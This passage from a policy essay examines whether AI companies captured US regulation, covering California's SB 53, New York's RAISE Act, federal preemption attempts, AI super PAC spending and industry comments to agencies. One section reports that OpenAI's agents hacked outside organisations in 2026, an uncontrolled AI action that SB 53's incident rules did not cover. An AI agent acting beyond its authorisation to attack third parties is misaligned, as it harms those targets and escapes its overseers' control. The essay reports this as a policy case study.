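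Some of the changes to SB 1047 were improvements, regardless of who asked for them. The first version required developers to publish uniform prices for access to their models, which had little to do with preventing catastrophes. The threat of a perjury charge might have discouraged honest developers from predicting anything about a technology they didn't fully understand. The bill also had critics outside the industry. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the August amendments but still saw substantial problems with the bill's underlying design.

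### The veto and the working group

Newsom gave two main reasons for his veto in September 2024. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

He then asked three people to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. Under the motto "trust but verify", the report argued that developers know most about their models, so the state should make them disclose what they know, and independent evaluators should be able to check it. It compared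 AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden their own research on the dangers of smoking.

In July, Wiener drew on the report to add transparency rules for the largest companies to SB 53, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The expanded bill also provided for independent audits starting in 2030.

### The September amendments

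The audits did not survive. A September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes that legislators had recently made "to address opposition concerns". Besides dropping the audits, they:

- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm;
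- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- let companies keep their risk assessments for internal models from the public and send the state confidential summaries;
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

The committee noted that audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Removing contractors from the whistleblower protections also excluded outside testers and auditors who reported a danger. Winshell (2025) criticised the narrower eligibility in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Even among a developer's own employees, the main protections cover only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who found a danger while doing other work might not qualify.

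Three trade bodies, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, welcomed the amendments but still opposed the bill without further changes. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected to the revenue threshold. They pointed out that the working group had advised against rules based on a developer's size because small companies could build risky models too, and they gave DeepSeek as an example.

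Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for exempting smaller companies. That doesn't rule out capture, but the trade bodies came closer than Anthropic to asking for a rule that would burden newcomers. They may also have expected a bill covering more companies to attract more opposition.

Supporters included the state's main labour federation, the service workers' union SEIU, the University of California and research groups such as Redwood Research. The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 37 to 0. With that much support, legislators had little need to win over more colleagues, but they still needed the governor's signature. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. His office said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) that the law would protect public safety while letting the industry keep innovating.

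### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had settled the text of SB 53. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says her approval depended on an agreement to amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

| | RAISE before the amendments | RAISE as amended |
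|---|---|---|
| Scope | More than 10²⁶ operations and a computing cost above $100 million | The same models as in California, with most duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Enforcement | Fines sought by the attorney general | The same, plus an office that can make rules |
| Outside audits | In early drafts | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
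| New agency | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The fine amounts come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final act also lacks the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The AI industry later funded an election campaign against one of those sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores.

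New York's changes also have a more ordinary explanation. Complying with two similar laws costs companies less than complying with two different ones, and President Trump had just issued an executive order against state AI regulation, which gave states a reason to present a common front. But New York could have matched California's definitions without cutting its fines by 90 percent. Once California had accepted a $1 million limit, anyone who wanted a lower fine in New York could argue for it on grounds of consistency.

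New York borrowed from California's law but kept the 72-hour deadline and gave its new office the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will pay assessments to fund the oversight. If companies had controlled the negotiations, they would probably not have agreed to pay for a new regulator.

### Applying the capture test

The shift from SB 1047 to SB 53 combines two changes, and the evidence for capture is better for one than for the other.

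The removal of audits comes close to meeting the test. The July bill followed the working group's report on audits, and neither side's lobbyists wrote that report. The September bill dropped the audits, as the bill's opponents wanted. A legislative committee gave the reason in writing, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise reported that lobbying had weakened the law. However, the committee did not record who had asked for each change, so the audits may have been removed for another reason, such as a warning from Newsom's office.

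Legislators may also have doubted that there were enough competent auditors. The shortage was a serious problem in 2025, but the audits would not have begun until 2030, and the legislature could have postponed the requirement if auditors were still scarce by then.

The loss of liability is harder to call capture. The report dealt mainly with transparency, incident reporting, scope and independent evaluation, so it provides no clear standard for how liable a developer should be. The nearest benchmark is SB 1047 itself, which both houses passed. Google, Meta and OpenAI disliked the bill and Governor Newsom vetoed it, but he may have agreed with them on the merits.

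Newsom's explanation for vetoing SB 1047 does not fully fit SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold for most duties, so it focuses at least as much on the largest developers as the earlier bill, which he said might give the public false security. His second reason holds up better, because he commissioned a study and SB 53 was based partly on it. He may also have decided that a crude threshold mattered less when the duties were light.

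A governor of California has reason to worry about losing AI companies even if they don't threaten to leave. Newsom was making economic policy if he acted on his own view of the state's economy, but it was material capture if he gave way to a private threat. Correspondence between his office and the companies before the veto would help show which happened, as would any list of changes he demanded in 2025.

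The evidence of capture is stronger across both bills than in any single decision. SB 53 and RAISE each lost their outside audit requirements and had their maximum fines cut by more than half before they were final, and companies had lobbied for weaker rules each time. Even so, this would be weak capture in Moss and Carpenter's sense, because the laws still require disclosures that states could not previously demand, and nothing suggests that the public would be better off without them.

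Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report on how to implement SB 53. His move is not good evidence that the company influenced the working group, whose report supported more outside checking than the law contains.

### The narrower law in 2026

An early failure of SB 53 came from its definition of an incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply when OpenAI's agents hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026. Wiener called the gap a mistake. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack by a model counts if it causes catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

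SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under that wording, a company would probably have had to report the hacks within 72 hours. The hacks became public anyway, but the state had no right to be told about them. This is some of the best evidence that the public lost something when SB 53 was narrowed, since a reporting system is most useful if it collects warnings before a disaster.

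Newsom responded on 18 September with an executive order. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the order told agencies to speed up the state's new audit laws and to recommend what to do about mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors, kill switches and wider incident reporting. The bill he vetoed had included compulsory audits and a shutdown capability. Audits remain optional for developers under the new laws. One law creates government-approved auditors whom companies may hire, and the other will require auditors to register from 2029.

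CBS News (2026) reported that at the start of December, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator proposed a bill with "speed limits" on AI development. Even if companies captured the state's policy in 2025, they have not stopped its officials from proposing further regulation.

The public still knows little about how well SB 53 works. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incident reports until January 2027, and that summary will be anonymized. The state's technology department must then also begin advising the legislature on whether to change the law's definitions of covered models and developers. New York's law takes effect the same month, and its 72-hour rule will test Anthropic's argument that such a short deadline distracts people responding to an incident.

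## Election spending and the attempt to override state AI laws

Companies that dislike the laws in California and New York can ask the federal government to override them. A valid federal law displaces any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Since 2025, parts of the AI industry have sought this kind of preemption and spent heavily on congressional elections, partly to get it.

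Whether preemption favours industry depends on what replaces the state laws. Replacing California's law with stricter federal tests would protect the public better, but if Congress banned state laws without replacing them, AI developers would face little besides the general law of negligence and fraud.

### The preemption fight

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years, without creating federal rules to replace them. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both joined the push for this moratorium, according to *Silicon Valley is pouring millions into pro-AI PACs to sway midterms*. Senators tied it to federal broadband money and then tried to shorten it to five years, but the compromise collapsed when Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had negotiated it, withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate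 voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost.

Republican leaders failed to revive the idea of overriding state AI laws in that year's defence bill, so President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.

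The order did not cancel any state law. A president can direct federal agencies, but only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress has given it, can displace what a state has enacted. The privacy group EPIC takes this view and has contested every federal preemption move since the order, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's AI law became the test case in court, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

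| Measure | What it would do to state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Stop states from enforcing most of them for ten years | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing directly; federal agencies sue states or withhold money | In force |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Bar states from making their own AI rules, so that Congress can set a national standard | Not enacted |
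| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Override laws on AI development for three years | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois | Not enacted |

The June draft offered much more in return than the moratorium had. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Neither California nor New York requires audits, so on this point the draft was stricter than the laws it would have displaced. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden only state laws on AI development, which suggests that many state laws on how businesses use AI would have survived.

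The draft still drew opposition from unions and consumer advocates, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

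### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with the candidates it supports. It must name its donors, but a donor can be a non-profit that keeps its own donors secret. Both large AI networks include such a non-profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones |
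| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Anthropic, through the affiliated non-profit |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Spent on candidates by 22 June 2026 | $26.3 million | $18.9 million |

The spending figures come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker built on official filings. Meta had spent another $1.9 million by then and held far more in committees it had not yet used.

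Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). By April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The tracker put the total at a little over $95 million. The difference may be pledges or money held by the network's non-profit, Build American AI. The non-profit also lobbied for preemption, and Common Dreams reports that it urged Congress to adopt the White House framework. It is also unclear where some of the network's money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware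 companies, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Anthropic stipulated that the money could not be spent on elections, as Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Amodei gave $1 million of his own. The stipulation matters less than it seems to, because paying for a group's other work frees the rest of its money for elections. Public First's head, the former congressman Brad Carson, says the group had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything, which would make it more than an arm of Anthropic.

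AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White, which Stan cites. That was only about 2 percent of the $3.69 billion that all outside groups spent on congressional races, a total given in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). But the super PACs could concentrate their money on a few candidates, and they spent more than a quarter of it on one of them.

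### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a state assembly member, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its main target. The district is one of the most Democratic in the country, so the decisive contest was the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026.

Think Big attacked early, and Jobs and Democracy did not catch up until the final week. The tracker's entries show the running totals.

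| Date | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | $2.4 million | $0.7 million |
| 5 June | $6.3 million | $3.5 million |
| 13 June | $6.8 million | $5.7 million |
| 22 June | $8.1 million | $10.8 million |

Later filings raised the total spent supporting Bores. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks together, which implies about $13 million in support of Bores, while Stan puts Public First's spending at about $15 million. Sledge's total works out to almost $200 for every vote cast. Think Big alone spent more than twice what Bores's campaign had raised by early June.

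Some of Think Big's advertisements attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Bores said he had left because of that work, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, was among the donors to the network that paid for the advertisements. Leading the Future also called Bores's views extreme and said Anthropic and its investors had bought him, a claim several of his opponents repeated. Bores replied that the race was between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who did not.

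Leading the Future has avoided mentioning AI elsewhere. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement the network ran for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate, that did not mention the technology. If voters never hear that a candidate's position on AI is the reason for an advertisement, the election result is weak evidence of what they think of that position.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, by 38.9 percent to 34.9 percent, or 4,303 votes. Bores would have won if about 2,200 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. The advertisements could therefore have decided the race, but so could many other things, including Lasher's support from Governor Hochul, the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, whom City & State (2026) listed among the night's winners.

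Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him close to a seat in Congress (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). This is possible, but one early February poll put Bores at 9 percent and Lasher at 8. Lasher rose further without being the industry's target, so Bores might have risen anyway as voters began to pay attention.

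The race reveals even less about AI policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Carson said before the vote that Public First would "win either way". Leading the Future spent $8 million, and the seat still went to a supporter of the law it disliked. The group may have spent the money to warn other politicians, and their later votes and bills would show whether they heeded the warning.

### Becker's competing pressure groups

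The economist Gary Becker described contests of this kind in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). Stigler had stressed the advantage a small, organised industry has over a public that pays little attention, and Becker asked what happens when the groups that would lose also organise.

In his model, one group seeks a subsidy and another pays the tax that funds it. Each spends money and effort on political pressure, and the outcome depends on both. Influence is zero-sum:

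I_s + I_t = 0,

where I_s is the influence of the subsidised group and I_t that of the taxed group. If one side gains influence, the other loses the same amount. Each group keeps spending until one more dollar of pressure would bring its members only one more dollar of benefit.

A group's influence depends on how much pressure it produces relative to its rivals. Much of the two sides' spending cancels out, so both could save money by cutting back together, but neither can safely do so alone. A wasteful policy is harder to win because its opponents lose more. If a subsidy is worth $1 to the industry, everyone else has more reason to fight it if it costs them $3 than if it costs them $1.10.

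Becker did not tie his argument to one formula, but a simple one illustrates it. Suppose an industry that spends A, against opponents who spend B, gets this share of what it wants:

A / (A + B).

Suppose each side gets its way in proportion to its share of spending. If AI companies spend $100 million on weaker rules and campaigners spend $10 million against them, the companies get 91 percent of what they want. If companies with half of that money change sides, the remaining companies spend $50 million against $60 million and get 45 percent, although total spending is still $110 million.

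Public First moved money in roughly this way. WYSU quoted White as saying that the political antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The industry was also divided over the moratorium, which Amodei had publicly opposed. A legislator who wants to regulate AI can now hope for help from one part of the industry against another, which Stigler's theory would not lead us to expect.

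But rival networks offset each other's influence only where they disagree. Both accept some guardrails, and Anthropic's own draft bill would have displaced state laws on frontier AI. Both networks also paid to support the same Republican, Kevin Hern, in Oklahoma's Senate primary. If they agree on a rule that harms the public, the competition Becker describes gives no protection unless someone outside the industry can pay to oppose it.

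The cryptocurrency industry was more united than the AI industry, but its election spending still had limited success. Leading the Future copied the model of Fairshake, crypto's main super PAC, and the two share a strategist, according to White's publication, Citation Needed. Crypto groups spent about $170 million on the midterms, and no part of their industry funded a comparable campaign against them. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half the super PAC's money backed losing candidates. White thinks much of crypto's power in Congress had come from legislators' fear of its money.

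Becker's model also allows for groups that are bad at turning money into pressure. If an advertisement makes voters angry at the company that paid for it, more spending can reduce the company's influence. By the autumn the AI networks seemed to fear this. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the largest of these efforts, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Her Democratic opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", and she lost.

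### Federal measures that companies opposed

The US government has adopted rules that AI and chip companies fought, which would be surprising if those companies had captured it. The clearest examples are export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, which Nvidia publicly attacked. In April the Trump administration required a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under earlier limits, and the company expected to lose $5.5 billion as a result.

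The Trump administration reversed both measures. It withdrew the first in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and in July it agreed to let H20 sales resume after Jensen Huang lobbied the president. That December, Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip. These reversals are stronger evidence for capture than the original rules are against it, though Trump had reasons of his own, including trade talks with China and a share of the sales revenue for the government.

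In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chip makers and cloud companies could lose business as a result, but that does not prove they opposed the rule, which would count against capture only if they fought it and lost. American AI developers may gain from the rule because it hinders their Chinese competitors, and Anthropic has long campaigned for tighter chip controls.

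### Attempts and outcomes

Companies and their investors tried to override state AI laws. They supported the moratorium, created Leading the Future with preemption among its aims, and backed politicians who agreed with them. In May 2026 American Mission spent $260,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, ten days before he and Trahan released their draft. The network was more likely rewarding an ally than changing his mind, since Obernolte had already defended the moratorium a year earlier, before Leading the Future existed.

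The attempt to override state AI laws had failed in Congress by December 2026. The state laws are still in force, and the full Senate voted heavily against preemption in its only vote on the question. Public opinion is a good explanation for the failure, but it explains the Senate vote less well. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. However, the Senate struck out the moratorium sixteen months before that election, when AI mattered less to voters. State officials of both parties also had their own reason to defend their powers.

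The executive order is the strongest evidence of capture here, because it moved federal policy toward what Leading the Future's donors wanted and offered no federal safeguards to replace the state laws it targeted. Several of those donors had also given heavily to Trump. The main rival explanation is the administration's ideology. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, seven months before Leading the Future began, and his advisers argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China win the AI race.

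Many Republicans believe that states should govern themselves, so ideology explains the wish to deregulate better than it explains the attempt to override state laws. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia then campaigned against AI super PAC money, won his election to the state senate in June and promised to keep working on AI. Early drafts of the executive order, and records of who asked for its provisions, would help show how much of it came from companies. Whatever its origin, the order's effect on the public depends largely on whether courts strike down state laws or states abandon them to keep their federal money.

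Election spending could also deter legislators from introducing AI bills, as Bores warned the campaign against him would. Election results would not show this effect, and a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record. One test would be whether, in districts where a super PAC could plausibly threaten them, fewer legislators sponsor AI bills in 2027 or those who do propose weaker rules. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough to repeat its campaign against Bores twice.

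## Evidence that companies and others send to US agencies

If Congress passes a federal AI law, agencies will have to write many of the detailed rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out how they do this. An agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, considers them, and publishes a final rule with an explanation. Opponents can then ask a court to strike the rule down, and may succeed if the agency ignored a serious objection. Lawyers call this procedure notice and comment. Agencies can skip it for good cause, such as a natural disaster, according to GAO, the auditor that works for Congress. The Trump administration has also relied on this exception, which courts read narrowly, as Barthold points out in *Does the Trump Administration Have "Good Cause" to Skip Notice and Comment?*

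### How too much information can help industry

Moss and Carpenter count the comment period among American regulation's defences against capture. But it may also cause capture, as Wagner argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). An agency has to consider everything it receives, and a court may refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised in time. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to raise every point they can, with supporting data. The agency answers at length to protect itself in court, and the documents become so long and technical that only well-paid specialists can follow them. Wagner noted in a later version of the article that administrative law does nothing to ensure everyone else can keep up.

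Suppose an agency proposes a testing rule for AI models, and a developer replies with 900 pages containing 300 objections. A consumer group with one lawyer responds to 50 of them. The agency hears only from the developer on the other 250, and it may accept some because nobody has explained why it shouldn't. This could happen even if everything the developer wrote were true and the officials were doing their best.

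Wagner would call this information capture, but Carpenter and Moss might not, because they require intent. The developer's lawyers may only have been protecting the company's right to sue. An internal instruction to overwhelm the agency with paperwork would show that intent.

The theory fits AI policy imperfectly so far. Agencies have often issued requests for information about AI, in which they ask general questions and do not propose a binding rule. They have no legal duty to answer the replies, so they can ignore a 900-page reply.

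### What commenters cite

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence that people send to agencies about AI. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and chose 40 dockets (files for individual proposals or requests) at ten agencies. Each docket was closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. Of the 13,698 comments on these dockets, the researchers excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also excluded longer form letters and supplementary attachments, leaving 2,664 substantive comments.

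The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. To check the results, they marked 4,813 pieces of citation text by hand in 101 comments. About 80 percent of what the model extracted was correct, and it found between 81 and 90 percent of what the researchers had marked. They sorted 26,540 citations by type, and more than half were to websites. They also sorted the commenters into six groups using another AI tool, which classified 84 of 100 test organisations correctly. Random errors in this sorting would tend to make the groups look more alike than they are.

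Longer comments usually contain more citations, so the researchers had to separate the effect of length from the effect of who was writing. They used a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary widely:

log(expected citations) = a + b + 1.26 × (log words − average log words) + u + v.

Here a is the baseline for a business, and b is the difference from that baseline for another type of commenter. The term u allows for organisations that cite unusually much or little, and v allows for dockets that attract unusually many or few citations. For universities, b is 0.876, so a university gives e^0.876 = 2.40 times as many citations as a business in a comment of equal length.

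| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| Government | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade association | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |

The differences among the top four groups are small enough to be due to chance. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did (8.16 times in the paper's figure, 7.84 in its text), though the table for this analysis lists only 26 dockets. Trade associations and businesses cited research at about the same rate, but trade associations cited legal sources 3.33 times as often. Companies may be leaving the legal arguments to their trade associations.

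Businesses could still be overwhelming agencies with documented evidence, even though they don't cite more than everyone else in this comparison. The comparison holds comment length constant, whereas Wagner's theory is about volume. In this model, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. A business that writes twice as much as a university therefore supplies about as many citations, and gives officials twice as much to read.

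Citations are also a poor measure of control over what regulators know. A developer that describes its own unreleased model may have nothing to cite, and the agency may have no other source. A count of citations wouldn't show what a company had withheld about its models. The study didn't assess the quality of the cited sources or how commenters used them.

### Self-citation and preprints

Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how often they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, because earlier research on public health had found that industry commenters cited their own evidence more often than others did. Of 779 commenters, 55.8 percent cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 commenters accounted for 54.8 percent of all 3,817 self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities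 and 6 trade associations. The researchers could identify who wrote a research article more easily than who wrote a web page, so they probably missed more self-citations by businesses than by universities.

Preprints, papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9 percent of the citations to research. After allowing for length and for differences between organisations, the researchers found that no group relied on preprints significantly more than another. But 64.1 percent of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and preprints are normal in computer science. Tran and colleagues' table shows that universities' own research made up 40.3 percent of the works they cited, compared with 15.6 percent for businesses. This contradicts the researchers' statement that businesses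 refer to their own research most often.

Tran and colleagues conclude that civil society groups act as "honest brokers" who widen the range of policies that regulators consider, while businesses argue for a particular policy. This goes beyond their data, because they did not record which policies the comments supported, and a campaign group can cite many varied sources in support of a single demand.

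### Whether comments change rules

The study could not test whether the evidence changed policy, partly because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. Research on older rules gives some idea of what to expect. Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that business commenters influenced the final rules but other commenters did not. Business influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of commenters, as one would expect if agencies give way when they hear mostly from one side.

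Alexander Love later studied 854 rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

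Both findings can be true. Suppose an agency cites 90 comments and changes its rule in response to 30 of them. Two-thirds of the cited comments did not change the rule, but if businesses sent 25 of the 30 that did, they still had most of the influence. Love's result mainly shows that a mention in the agency's explanation doesn't prove a comment changed the rule. It also fits Wagner's account of how officials spend their time, since they had to write answers to comments that changed nothing.

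*When Will They Listen?*, a study published by the Mercatus Center, found that agencies writing economically important rules made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, much more often than requests to change policy.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied individual duties within Environmental Protection Agency rules, such as a deadline or a reporting requirement. The agency revised 69.0 percent of the duties that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the others. Within a single rule, the link between comments and revisions was too weak to be sure of, and most of the revised duties had received no comments. An agency that changes a rule in industry's favor after a comment period may therefore have done so for its own reasons.

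Companies can also make their case in person. A Center for Progressive Reform study of meetings at the White House office that reviews draft rules found that 65 percent of participants represented regulated industries and 12 percent represented public interest groups. Rules discussed at these meetings were 29 percent more likely to change than other rules, although lobbyists may have sought meetings about rules that were already most likely to change. Tran and colleagues' data don't cover private meetings, so a company that cites little evidence in its written comment may have supplied much more in person.

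### OpenAI's requests and the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy requested ideas for an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, replied with 15 pages of proposals. They resemble the typical business comment in Tran and colleagues' study in that they link to surveys, web pages and OpenAI's own publications but not to any research article. Lehane claims that a given level of AI becomes about ten times cheaper every year, and supports this only with OpenAI's own prices.

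The administration published its plan on 23 July, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text. Three of OpenAI's requests had quite different outcomes.

| OpenAI's request in March | The plan in July | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | Partly: agencies should limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules | Google; supporters of the moratorium in Congress |
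| Protection for training on copyrighted material | No policy action | Google |
| Exclusions from environmental review for AI infrastructure | Yes, for data centres | The administration's earlier changes to environmental review |

Google's submission largely echoed OpenAI's, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025). OpenAI wanted federal law to override state rules on the security of frontier models, and acknowledged that this would take an act of Congress. The plan instead used federal money as leverage, much as senators had tried to do with the moratorium they abandoned three weeks earlier, and said the government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. The funding idea therefore more likely came from Congress than from OpenAI's letter, though OpenAI had also supported the moratorium.

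The plan gave the two companies nothing on copyright. Courts were already considering whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, so the administration may have left the question to them. The companies also faced opposition. Tran and colleagues reproduce two versions of a form letter in which an animation artist and a small-business owner attack OpenAI and Google for seeking special treatment under copyright law. The researchers excluded such letters from their analysis, in part because earlier work had found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on rules.

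The closest match is on environmental review. OpenAI suggested "categorical exclusions", which let agencies skip a detailed review for types of project that normally do little environmental harm, and the plan proposed new ones for data centres. But according to the plan, the administration had already changed environmental review rules at almost every relevant agency, so officials may not have needed persuading.

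Others had made many of the plan's less controversial proposals before OpenAI wrote its letter. According to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026), an earlier congressional report had made 89 recommendations, many of which align with the plan, including better AI evaluations and more computing power for researchers. The overlap between OpenAI's letter and the plan is therefore weak evidence of capture, though officials could have borrowed from the letter without crediting it, which OpenAI allowed.

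### Publicly funded advocates

If agencies hear too much from one side, the government could pay someone to argue the other. In 1975 Congress let the Federal Trade Commission pay the costs of people who could not otherwise afford to take part in its rulemaking, but later repealed the programme. California's utilities commission still makes utilities pay the costs of consumer groups that contribute substantially to its decisions.

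For AI, a public advocate's office could hire engineers to read developers' submissions, check their claims and file objections that the agency would have to consider. That legal duty, which companies use now, would then benefit the public too. But the documents would become even longer, so the government might also need to limit the length of comments.

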